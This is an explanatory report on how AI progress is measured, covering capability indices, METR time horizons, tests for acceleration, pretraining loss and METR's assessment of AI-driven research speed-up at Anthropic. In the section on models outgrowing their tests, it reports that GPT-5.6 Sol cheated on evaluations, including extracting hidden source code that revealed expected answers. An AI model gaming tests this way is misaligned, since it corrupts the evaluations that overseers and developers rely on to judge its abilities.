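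The tests can contain mistakes. In October 2026, Epoch AI announced four new reviews of tests, in which it verified one test and judged three to be flawed. It did not have enough information to judge four others. Wrong answer keys prevent even a perfect model from scoring 100%, but the basic formula assumes that a score of 100% is possible.

### How precise are the scores?

The table shows some of the record scores that Epoch AI had calculated by September 2026, with 90% confidence intervals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no intervals because they define the scale.

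| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 121–130 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | Fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 | 141–144 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | Fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155 | 153–157 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 | 159–166 |

The rise from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5 is far larger than the uncertainty in either score, so the index is good evidence that the best models improved a lot. It is less useful for measuring small differences between recent models. Claude Fable 5's interval is more than 6 points wide, equivalent to over five months of progress at the recent rate. Few tests are hard enough to separate the leading models and also have results for most of them.

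Scores also change after release because Epoch AI fits all the models and tests together, so a new result for one model can slightly alter the score of another. Lee gave Astra 166, but Epoch AI put it at 169 in November, when Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record of 174. That 3-point revision was larger than the 2-point lead over Fable 5.1 that Lee had reported.

Epoch AI had changed its method by then. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes the new version, which gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between models. Scores for models stronger than GPT-4 moved by only about 1 point on average. Astra now has a 99% probability of being more capable than Fable 5.1, but only a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. These probabilities apply to the ability that the index measures, and don't account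 for the possibility that someone with different priorities would have chosen other tests.

### A second index and Hanson's request

The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes another broad measure, the Intelligence Index, and releases numbered versions as the tests change. In version 4.3, the company replaced one programming test with a newer edition and added AutomationBench-AA, which tests whether AI agents can automate office workflows. That test's questions are private, so developers can't easily train on them.

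The same models are near the top of both indices, but the distances between them differ. On the Intelligence Index, Astra and Fable 5.1 tie at 53, Claude Opus 5 scores 51 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scores 47, so the gap between Opus 5 and Sol is two thirds as large as the gap between Astra and Sol. On the ECI, Opus 5 and Sol were only about half a point apart, roughly an eighth of the gap between Astra and Sol. An analyst would get quite different estimates from the two indices of how much each release had advanced the field.

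Both indices also leave cost out of the main score. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports it separately, and found that Astra matched Fable 5.1 at $3.26 per task instead of $7.63. A company that runs millions of tasks might consider that saving a bigger advance than a few extra points.

The ECI provides part of the weighted score that Hanson wanted for each advance. It covers several years on one scale, so subtracting the previous record from a new one gives the size of each advance. Fable 5.2, for example, beat the previous record by 5 points. But the index scores finished models, so it can't separate the effect of a new idea from that of a larger budget. Its weights also come from statistical patterns in the results, not from anyone's judgement of importance.

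To add that judgement, one could start with Epoch AI's separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. But these cover only three fields, and Epoch AI scales them all to the level of the general index. They can show that one model is relatively strong in mathematics, but not that AI as a whole is better at mathematics than at software engineering.

A simpler option is to change the tests and see whether the conclusion holds. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes a plan to let users choose their own tests. Someone who thinks mathematics has too much influence could then remove most of the maths tests and check whether progress still appears to have sped up.

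## Testing whether a trend has sped up

Acceleration means a lasting rise in the rate of progress on a stated metric and scale. The scale matters because the same data can show acceleration on one scale and a steady rate on another. Researchers can check a reported speed-up by changing the scale or by removing the maths tests from an index.

### The same record on two scales

A time horizon that doubles every seven months, for example, is steady on a logarithmic scale but accelerates in hours. Both descriptions are correct.

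Counting in hours can give strange results. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6, released ten weeks later, had one of 719 minutes. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) points out that this would make one update a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Any metric that more than doubles between two releases gives the same result.

If g(x) converts a score x to a new scale, the score changes on the new scale at g′(x) times its original speed, where g′(x) is the slope of g at x. A steady rise in x becomes an acceleration if g gets steeper as x increases, and a slowdown if g flattens. For any score that keeps rising, some choice of g makes the trend a straight line.

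Lewis argues that AI capability has no natural unit that could settle which scale is right. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test isn't 50% better at maths than someone who gets 4. He suspects that measuring tasks by the hours people need exaggerates progress, because those hours rise exponentially with difficulty. A problem that takes a doctoral student an hour might take most people months of study, but few would call the student hundreds of times as capable.

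One reply is that some scales matter for their own sake. Employers pay for work by the hour, so there is more reason to count in hours when estimating how much paid work AI could do than when comparing how clever two AI models are. Lewis himself thinks economic measures are the least bad, because people already care about money and jobs.

Changing a metric's scale can't easily remove a sharp bend in its trend. Suppose a score rises by 6 points a year until some date and by 14 points a year after it. A smooth conversion to another scale multiplies both rates by the same number at that point, so the second is still 2.3 times the first. To straighten the line, the conversion would itself have to bend sharply at exactly the score AI had reached on that date. If several metrics bend together, each would need a conversion that bends in the right place. A sudden bend on several metrics is therefore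 stronger evidence of a speed-up than a gentle curve on one.

### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon, which expresses AI ability in human working time. Co-author David Rein describes some of the tasks in a podcast interview, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. An easy one is to identify which of several files probably contains a password, which takes a person a few seconds. A medium one is to write a short script to process a small data file, which takes an experienced data scientist a few minutes. One of the hardest is to repair a neural network whose internal representation of words has been scrambled, which takes machine-learning engineers about eight hours.

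*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the 228 tasks METR was using by early 2026. Software engineers typically made about four attempts at each task. METR ignored the failed attempts and took the geometric mean of the successful times, so successful attempts of 1, 2 and 4 hours would give a task length of 2 hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measurement and used an expert's figure instead.

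AI models then attempt the same tasks several times. For each model, METR fits an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success, p, to the task length, t:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here α reflects the model's ability and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When p is 50%, the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β). If α is 6, β is 1 and t is in minutes, the model succeeds half the time on 64-minute tasks. The same curve gives a time horizon of about 24 minutes at an 80% success rate.

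The time horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an AI system can work unsupervised. In a January 2026 note, one of the original researchers at METR explained that AI systems usually finish these tasks much faster than people do. Horizons also vary by field. They are about as long in mathematics as in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at its screen.

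### Doubling times

The original paper found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025), Ryan Greenblatt put the doubling time at around 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The 2025 figure covered less than eight months, or fewer than two doublings, so a single unusual model could have changed it considerably.

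METR (2026) recalculated the trend that January with a larger set of tasks. The doubling time since 2019 was about 196 days on both the old and new tasks. For models from 2023 onwards, it was 165 days on the old tasks and 131 on the new. Recent progress therefore looked 18% faster than the long-run average on the old tasks and 50% faster on the new ones.

The latest estimate comes from METR's November 2026 update. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the current doubling time as about 3.6 months. The table converts each estimate into growth per year.

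| Published | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| August 2025 | 2024 | 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| August 2025 | First part of 2025 | 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| January 2026, old tasks | 2023 onwards | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
| January 2026, new tasks | 2023 onwards | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| November 2026 | Recent models | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

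Faisal's article gives four months as the doubling time on METR's original chart, but four months is close to the later estimates. A reader who compared it with 3.6 months would conclude that little had changed, although the growth rate had nearly doubled since the original paper.

### Why a bend is easy to find

A breakpoint is the date at which a trend changes slope. To find one, a computer can fit a line with a bend at each possible date and keep the date that leaves the smallest errors. The resulting line always fits at least as well as a straight one, because a straight line is the special case where the slope stays the same. Random scatter will usually make some date look better than the rest.

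Suppose a test wrongly reports a bend in a straight trend 5% of the time. If an analyst used it to check ten possible dates for a bend and the results were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the true chance is lower, but still well above 5%.

Information criteria correct for this by adding a penalty for each adjustable quantity in a curve. The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, is n ln(RSS/n) + k ln n, where n is the number of observations, k is the number of adjustable quantities and RSS is the sum of the squared errors. The analyst chooses the curve with the lowest BIC. A line with one bend has two more adjustable quantities than a straight line, the date of the bend and the second slope. With 20 AI models, the bent line must therefore reduce the RSS by at least 26% to have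 the lower BIC. If the analyst had named the date in advance, a 14% reduction would be enough.

BIC assumes that the errors are independent, which is doubtful for AI models, since many are small updates of one another. Testing the curve on data not used to fit it is a more direct check. A false bend usually makes forecasts worse, because the forecaster extends the slope of the last segment, which random scatter has pushed too high or too low.

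Analysts can also drop one observation at a time and refit the curve. If the bend disappears when a particular AI model is left out, the evidence for acceleration depends on that model.

None of these checks corrects for an analyst who looked at many metrics and reported the one with the clearest bend.

### Epoch AI's test of four metrics

In April 2026, Epoch AI applied these methods to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of maths tests and an index made from WeirdML. It compared eight curves on each. In the formulas below, y is the score, t is the time in years since the first observation, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data.

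| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Progress never changes speed |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | Reasoning models have their own level and speed |
| Line with a possible bend | One line or two joined lines | Progress may change speed once |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Progress speeds up very gradually |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Speed rises by the same amount each year |
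| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ | Progress speeds up at a rate that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + beᶜᵗ | The rise in speed itself keeps growing |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | The score reaches infinity on a particular date |

Reasoning models are language models trained to work through a problem in many written steps before answering. OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024.

Epoch AI compared the curves by how well they forecast. For the ECI, the researchers used a procedure called expanding-window cross-validation. They first fitted each curve only to data up to June 2024 and used it to predict later scores. They then added one observation at a time, refitting the curve and making new predictions each time, until the data ran out. They had decided in advance to judge the curves mainly on predictions for the following six months, although they also calculated errors for shorter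 and longer periods.

A company that releases models more often can appear to make faster progress, so Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways. One version used only models that set a record, and another used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two used the best score on each day. The main conclusions were the same in all four.

Fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best forecasts overall on the ECI, the time horizon and the maths index. Reasoning models started higher than the others and then improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, a single line for all models gave the best forecasts.

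The researchers then dropped individual observations, or blocks of daily data, to see how often another curve would win. They treated a curve as one of the best if it beat the original winner in at least 5% of these trials. Several accelerating curves passed on each of the three metrics. The study gives good evidence that progress sped up, but it can't show whether progress is still speeding up, because the reasoning split implies a new steady rate and a hyperbola implies ever-faster progress.

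The forecasts also don't remove hindsight completely, because Epoch AI chose its eight curves after seeing that reasoning models had done well, and one of the eight has a separate line for those models.

### A jump and a faster rate

Epoch AI repeated the comparison on the ECI with data up to 1 September 2026. The best reasoning models had improved by 14 points a year and the best non-reasoning models by 6. When the first reasoning models came out, their trend line was already 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line, equal to about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate.

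Two DeepSeek models allow a close comparison because the company built its reasoning model R1 on the base version of its earlier model V3. V3 scored 133.1, and R1, released 25 days later, scored 139.7. At the rate non-reasoning models were improving, that rise would have taken about a year.

Progress remained fast after the jump, whereas a jump by itself would have raised the average rate only for a while. From o1 in December 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the record rose by 13.4 points a year, still more than twice the older rate.

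The jump in September 2024 also helps explain why Epoch AI's earlier analysis put the breakpoint in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. A line with one bend can't jump, so it has to steepen early to reach the higher level. If we extend the two lines from the September 2026 analysis backwards, they cross in early February 2024. A breakpoint in spring 2024 is therefore about what we would expect from a jump that September, and analysts shouldn't use it to date the cause or as evidence against reasoning training.

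### Could the tests have caused the bend?

Three metrics speeding up at the same time is strong evidence of faster progress only if they don't share the same flaw. Lewis suggests that they might. Around 2024, researchers published many new tests of mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, and these distinguish stronger AI models from weaker ones more clearly than older tests do. He estimates that this property, called discrimination, is about 1.5 times as high on average in tests released since the start of 2024 as in earlier ones. Scores could therefore start rising faster as AI models moved from the older tests to the newer ones, even if the models kept improving at a constant pace.

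METR's tasks also combine different sets. Most of the shortest tasks come from a set of single actions, such as picking the right file, and most of the longer ones come from a set of complete software projects. Finishing a project requires many actions to succeed in a row. If a project needs 20 independent actions, raising the success rate of each from 95% to 98% raises the chance of finishing from 36% to 67%. The growth rate of the time horizon might therefore change as models move from single actions to complete projects.

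The ECI's formula already allows tests to differ in discrimination, which should remove much of this effect. Lewis answers that the correction works only if scores on every test follow the same S-shaped curve, and real tests follow it only roughly. His explanation also fits WeirdML, a single test with fairly low discrimination that shows no bend.

It would be hard to explain the whole speed-up this way, however. The rate on the ECI more than doubled, so the correction would have to miss almost all of the artefact, and the artefact would have to be larger than the 1.5-fold difference Lewis found. Sharper tests probably exaggerated a real acceleration. Results from a single test with a range wide enough to measure the models of both 2022 and 2026 would help settle the question, but Epoch AI notes that few tests cover such a large range.

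Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up in fields where answers are harder to check than in programming and mathematics.

Recent results show that AI is weaker in such work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's new tests. In one, AI models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the institute's standard for an employee. These results show low performance, but someone would need to repeat the tests on later models to show that improvement is slow.

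### Models that outgrow their tests

METR can measure a time horizon well only if it has enough tasks that the best models fail. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) said that the original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, and that even the enlarged set was nearly saturated. When a model solves almost every task, the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50% is longer than any in the set, so the estimated time horizon depends on how the analyst extends the curve.

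The small number of long tasks adds to the problem. A model with a true success rate of 50% could easily solve anywhere from two to eight out of ten tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 12.5 times the bottom, which is equivalent to about 16 months of progress if the time horizon doubles every 131 days.

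Some models also cheat on evaluations. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR found that its time horizon estimate depended heavily on how it detected and counted such attempts.

The doubling time is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how the analysis treated the times humans took to complete tasks. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between people could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. Counting failed human attempts made horizons 28–47% longer. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, because multiplying every horizon by the same number doesn't affect how long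 it takes to double.

An error that grows with task length would be more serious. Suppose the measured horizon rises from 1 hour to 16 hours in 524 days, which is four doublings of 131 days each. If experts had guessed twice the true length for the longest tasks, the true horizon would have risen only to 8 hours, which is three doublings of about 175 days each. Most of the speed-up relative to the long-run doubling time of 196 days would vanish. METR acknowledged this risk in its January note, since most of the longer tasks had no human measurements. ErnestScribbler could not test a related possibility, that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people.

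Nguyen and Fithian questioned whether multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor always adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. They estimated the relationship from the data and found that tasks taking humans between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves also predicted success better on tasks left out of the fit.

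This could have undermined METR's trend, because models would appear to advance quickly through the flat region without improving much. But Nguyen and Fithian did not dispute the exponential trend. When they plotted their estimates of the models' underlying ability, the result was almost identical to METR's chart, because METR's simpler method assumes a straight-line relationship across all task lengths, which happens to smooth out the flat region.

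### Results since April 2026

Models released after Epoch AI's study provide a test that hindsight couldn't affect. A straight line fitted to the 11 record-setting reasoning models released before the study rises by 13.4 points a year. The table compares this line's forecasts with later records. It also shows the forecasts we would get if reasoning models had brought only a one-off jump, after which progress returned to the older rate.

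| Model | Release | Forecast after a jump only | Forecast at the faster rate | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 148 | 159 | 162 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 148 | 161 | 162 |
| GPT-6 Astra | By early September 2026 | 150 | 164 | 166 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 151 | 167 | 174 |

The faster trend has clearly continued. All four records were above the forecast, the first three by about two and a half points or less. The table uses Lee's score for Astra. Epoch AI later raised that score to 169, so revisions to the index may also explain part of Fable 5.2's lead over the forecast.

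Fable 5.2 could be the first sign of a second speed-up, but one model is weak evidence. Epoch AI had forecast the next record, with a 90% interval of about 164 to 174 in mid-November, and Fable 5.2 scored at the very top of that range. A few months earlier, the same chart could have suggested a slowdown. No model set a record between early June and the end of August, and the best score fell 2.5 points behind the trend before Astra caught up.

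METR's new measurements support the same conclusion. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the November update, which added much longer tasks. Faisal reports that recent models, including Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a 40-hour working week.

In January, Cotra had calculated that the older trend implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. She allowed for faster progress and guessed 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than 40. The reported figure is at the top of her expected range and about twice what the older trend implied. It is also less certain than the 2025 horizons, because METR estimated how long people would need for the added tasks.

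## Progress compared with what was spent on it

Time horizons and capability indices usually show progress per year, which a company can increase just by spending more. Analysts therefore also compare progress with the computing power, money or labour that went into it. Suppose every tenfold increase in training computation adds 10 points to a model's score. A company that increases its computation tenfold each year gains 10 points a year. If it then increases computation a hundredfold in one year, it gains 20 points, so its yearly progress doubles even though each tenfold increase still adds 10 points.

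The right baseline depends on the question. Someone who wants to know when AI will be able to do a particular job should measure progress per year, because it doesn't matter to them whether better ideas or bigger budgets brought the date forward. Judging whether the pace can last also requires measuring the inputs, since no budget can grow tenfold a year for long. AlphaGo is the classic example.

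| Progress per unit of | Question it answers | AlphaGo in early 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | When will AI reach a given level? | Perhaps a few years early |
| Computing power | Are the methods better, or only the machines bigger? | Probably some improvement in methods |
| Labour | Are researchers getting more done? | 15 to 20 people, against one or two on a rival program |
| Money | Can progress continue once budgets stop growing? | A large company's project in a field of small teams |

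### AlphaGo and its hardware

Hanson remembered reading that AlphaGo's performance was on trend for its computing power. He was probably thinking of Miles Brundage's post *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016), which came out the day before AlphaGo's match against the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo had already beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none.

DeepMind's chart showed AlphaGo far above Crazy Stone and Zen, two of the best earlier programs. But AlphaGo's largest version ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics chips, reportedly far more computing power than any earlier Go program had used. Brundage noted that with 48 processors and one graphics chip, AlphaGo was only slightly better than those programs, and possibly no better than the newest version of Zen.

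DeepMind tested AlphaGo on machines of many sizes. AlphaGo's Elo rating ranged from around 2,200 on the smallest to well over 3,000 on the largest, which is the difference between an amateur and a professional. On the Elo scale, a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. Going from one graphics chip to 280 takes about eight doublings, so each doubling added roughly 100 points, enough to win 64% of games against the version with half as many chips. *Performance Trends in AI* (2017) also concludes from DeepMind's results that exponential growth in hardware brought only linear growth in rating, or less.

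Brundage's conclusion was weaker than the one Hanson remembered. He thought AlphaGo was probably somewhat better than earlier programs on equal hardware, but wrote that it "isn't obvious" whether AlphaGo departed from a properly adjusted trend, because hardly anyone was modelling such trends. The best comparison would have been with Facebook's Go program, which also used graphics chips, but it was offline by then.

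Even the trend by date was nearly right. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the progress of Go programs and predicted superhuman play in four years, which was about one year too early. Progress then slowed for a while, so a forecaster who made the same extrapolation in 2015 would probably have predicted a later date.

Adjusting for hardware can also hide real advances, because extra hardware helps only if programs can use it. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* explains that extra processors became useful again only after 2006, when programmers adopted UCT, a search method that many processors can share. An analyst who credits all the later gains to processors overlooks the search method that made the extra processors useful. The same problem arises with the Transformer, whose advantage grew with the scale of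 training.

Brundage wanted to adjust for data and effort too. AlphaGo had learned from a large collection of human games, and he wrote that training it entirely by self-play would be more impressive. AlphaGo Zero was trained this way the next year, but according to OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, it used 300,000 times as much computation as AlexNet had in 2012.

### How fast algorithms improve

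Researchers define effective compute as training computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If a company trains a model with four times as much computation as last year, and its new methods need a third as much computation for the same result, its effective compute has grown twelvefold.

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by fixing a level of performance and tracking how much computation is needed to reach it. The table gives three estimates, converted to yearly rates.

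| Estimate | Performance tracked | Yearly gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from 2012 | Image recognition at AlexNet's level | 1.7-fold |
| Earlier estimate cited by Gundlach and colleagues, 2012–2023 | Text prediction | 2.5-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, December 2025 | General capability, on the scale behind the ECI | About 6-fold |

OpenAI's *AI and Efficiency* reports that the computation needed to reach the same image-recognition performance halved every 16 months. The total saving was 44-fold, while Moore's Law, the steady improvement in computer chips, would have cut costs only 11-fold over the same period. At the much faster rate of sixfold a year, a training run that cost $100 million would cost under $3 million two years later, if the price of computation stayed the same.

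The three figures don't prove that algorithmic progress has accelerated, because they measure different abilities and the most recent one covers more kinds of improvement. When analysts compare models' general capability with the computation used to train them, their estimate of algorithmic progress includes anything else that makes the models better, such as cleaner data.

In the 2010s, growth in effective compute came mostly from hardware and spending. OpenAI found that the computation used in the largest training runs was increasing about tenfold a year. If efficiency improved 1.7-fold a year across AI, as it did in image recognition, better algorithms contributed less than a fifth of the growth in effective compute, measured on a logarithmic scale.

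Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, describes nearly the reverse for the present. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to test their ideas.

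Kaplan adds that public estimates of this computation have typically been too high. If so, outsiders have probably underestimated algorithmic progress. An analyst who thinks a model used three times as much computation as it did will estimate its methods to be a third as efficient as they are. Overestimating every model by the same factor would leave the yearly rate unchanged, but overestimating later models by more would make algorithmic progress look slower than it was.

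### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Test scores mix the effects of several stages of training. In the first and usually largest stage, pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in an enormous collection of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. For N tokens, the loss is

L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Loss is also the logarithm of another measure, perplexity, so researchers call it log-perplexity.

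OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that most other abilities come from better prediction. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he published the company's loss record and proposed that AI developers use loss to set shared safety limits. The losses below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column converts each loss into the typical probability (a geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct token, assuming natural logarithms.

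| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

The full record covers 13 models, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits a line with one bend to this record. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the new one.

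The acceleration is surprising because loss normally gets harder to reduce. Researchers have found that loss roughly follows the scaling law L = E + A/Cᵅ, where C is effective compute, E is the loss from unpredictability that no model can remove, and A and α are constants. Each tenfold increase in C removes the same fraction of the remaining loss above E. If that fraction is 10% and the removable loss starts at 0.50, the first tenfold increase removes 0.050, the next 0.045 and the one after that 0.041. If effective compute grows steadily, the loss curve should therefore flatten.

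Under the law, if the effective compute behind OpenAI's base models had been growing tenfold a year before 2026, it would now have to be growing more than ten-million-fold a year. More likely, effective compute had hardly been growing before then, or OpenAI found methods that changed the law's constants.

Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. GPT-4.5, a larger model, was an exception. *gw's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, argues that the sharp fall in loss after GPT-5.2 came mostly from a backlog of improvements. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the model behind the first drop, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI had also failed to scale up pretraining during those two years, so it had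 spare computing power when it solved the problem.

On this explanation, the fairest rate is an average over both the stall and the catch-up. The loss fell by 0.15 between GPT-4 in March 2023 and the model with a loss of 0.76. If that model dates from autumn 2026, the average fall is about 0.043 a year, which is twice the earlier rate instead of seven times. This doesn't rule out a real acceleration, but the sevenfold figure is high largely because the loss fell so little during the stall. A few more models should help to show which explanation is right, because the rate should drop once a backlog runs out but stay high if research has become faster.

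Loss is also a poor guide to overall progress between 2023 and 2025, when it barely moved but the record ECI score rose from GPT-4's 126 to GPT-5.2 Pro's 155. Most of OpenAI's gains in those years came after pretraining, particularly from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Kaplan makes the same point about loss in general, since it does not depend on reinforcement learning.

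The mismatch is now reversed, as OpenAI's loss shows a sharp break and the capability indices show no comparable one. METR researchers proposed an explanation on 5 December, which Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes as a hypothesis. Models may differ in how well they use several tokens of output. Capability tests let a model write a long answer, so scores depend on that skill, whereas loss measures only one prediction at a time.

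Comparisons between companies are harder still, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 100. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 125, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.8. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) warns that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a shared limit on loss per token would make Anthropic's models look more advanced than they are. OpenAI also changed how it divides text with GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase reports concern that the published record may not correct for this. It also notes that the test sample was small and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact, though it doubts he is right.

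### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic gave outsiders a much closer look at its inputs. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training computation, headcount and use of AI, including results for unreleased models. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the METR staff did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or to the unreleased models.

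METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that one METR team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. The paper adds that, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities research.

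Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could help other AI developers move faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, which readers would need to compare Anthropic's progress with its inputs.

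The material that remains public is mainly an analysis of AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared the year from October 2025 with an earlier baseline. Bot Mutiny and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) give the baseline as March 2024 to October 2025, but *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes it as the previous twelve months. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

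| Analysis of Anthropic's models | Recent rate compared with the earlier one |
|---|---|
| AECI, METR's main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for that estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other reasonable analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

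The confidence interval covers the scatter in the data under one method, while the wider range shows how the estimate varies with the method. The lower end of the wider range, 1.1, is close to no acceleration. METR offers two possible reasons for the drop to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. Earlier scores for Anthropic's models may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than its competitors do.

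Unreleased models strengthen the case for a lasting acceleration. Mowshowitz says that the public models alone could show a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with the same pace before and after it. The internal models continue at the faster rate, which a jump alone doesn't easily explain. But a smaller change of pace still fits. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) replots the data and finds that a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate matches them quite well.

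METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. This counts against one explanation Todd had considered for Mythos, that Anthropic had increased its training computation by an unusual amount. Mythos cost users about five times as much as its predecessor, which suggested a model about five times as large. If METR is right, Anthropic has been getting more progress out of similar growth in computation, which a chart of progress by date cannot show.

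METR guesses that AI's help with research accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, and that other causes probably contributed when the speed-up began in late 2025. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the 80% figure from the public version.

Another possible explanation for Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025 is that the company scaled up reasoning training a year after OpenAI did, which would not require help from AI. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a long-running comment thread, that OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced this training. Anthropic's models show no speed-up that year, but show one of similar size in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough.

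This would also explain why the pace of the public ECI has not doubled twice. OpenAI set most of the records after its speed-up, and Anthropic took over after its later speed-up, so the industry's best score kept rising at about the same rate. The explanation fits the start of Anthropic's acceleration well, and METR partly agrees about that period. It explains less about why the pace stayed high through 2026. METR attributes that part mainly to AI, and outsiders lack the evidence about it.

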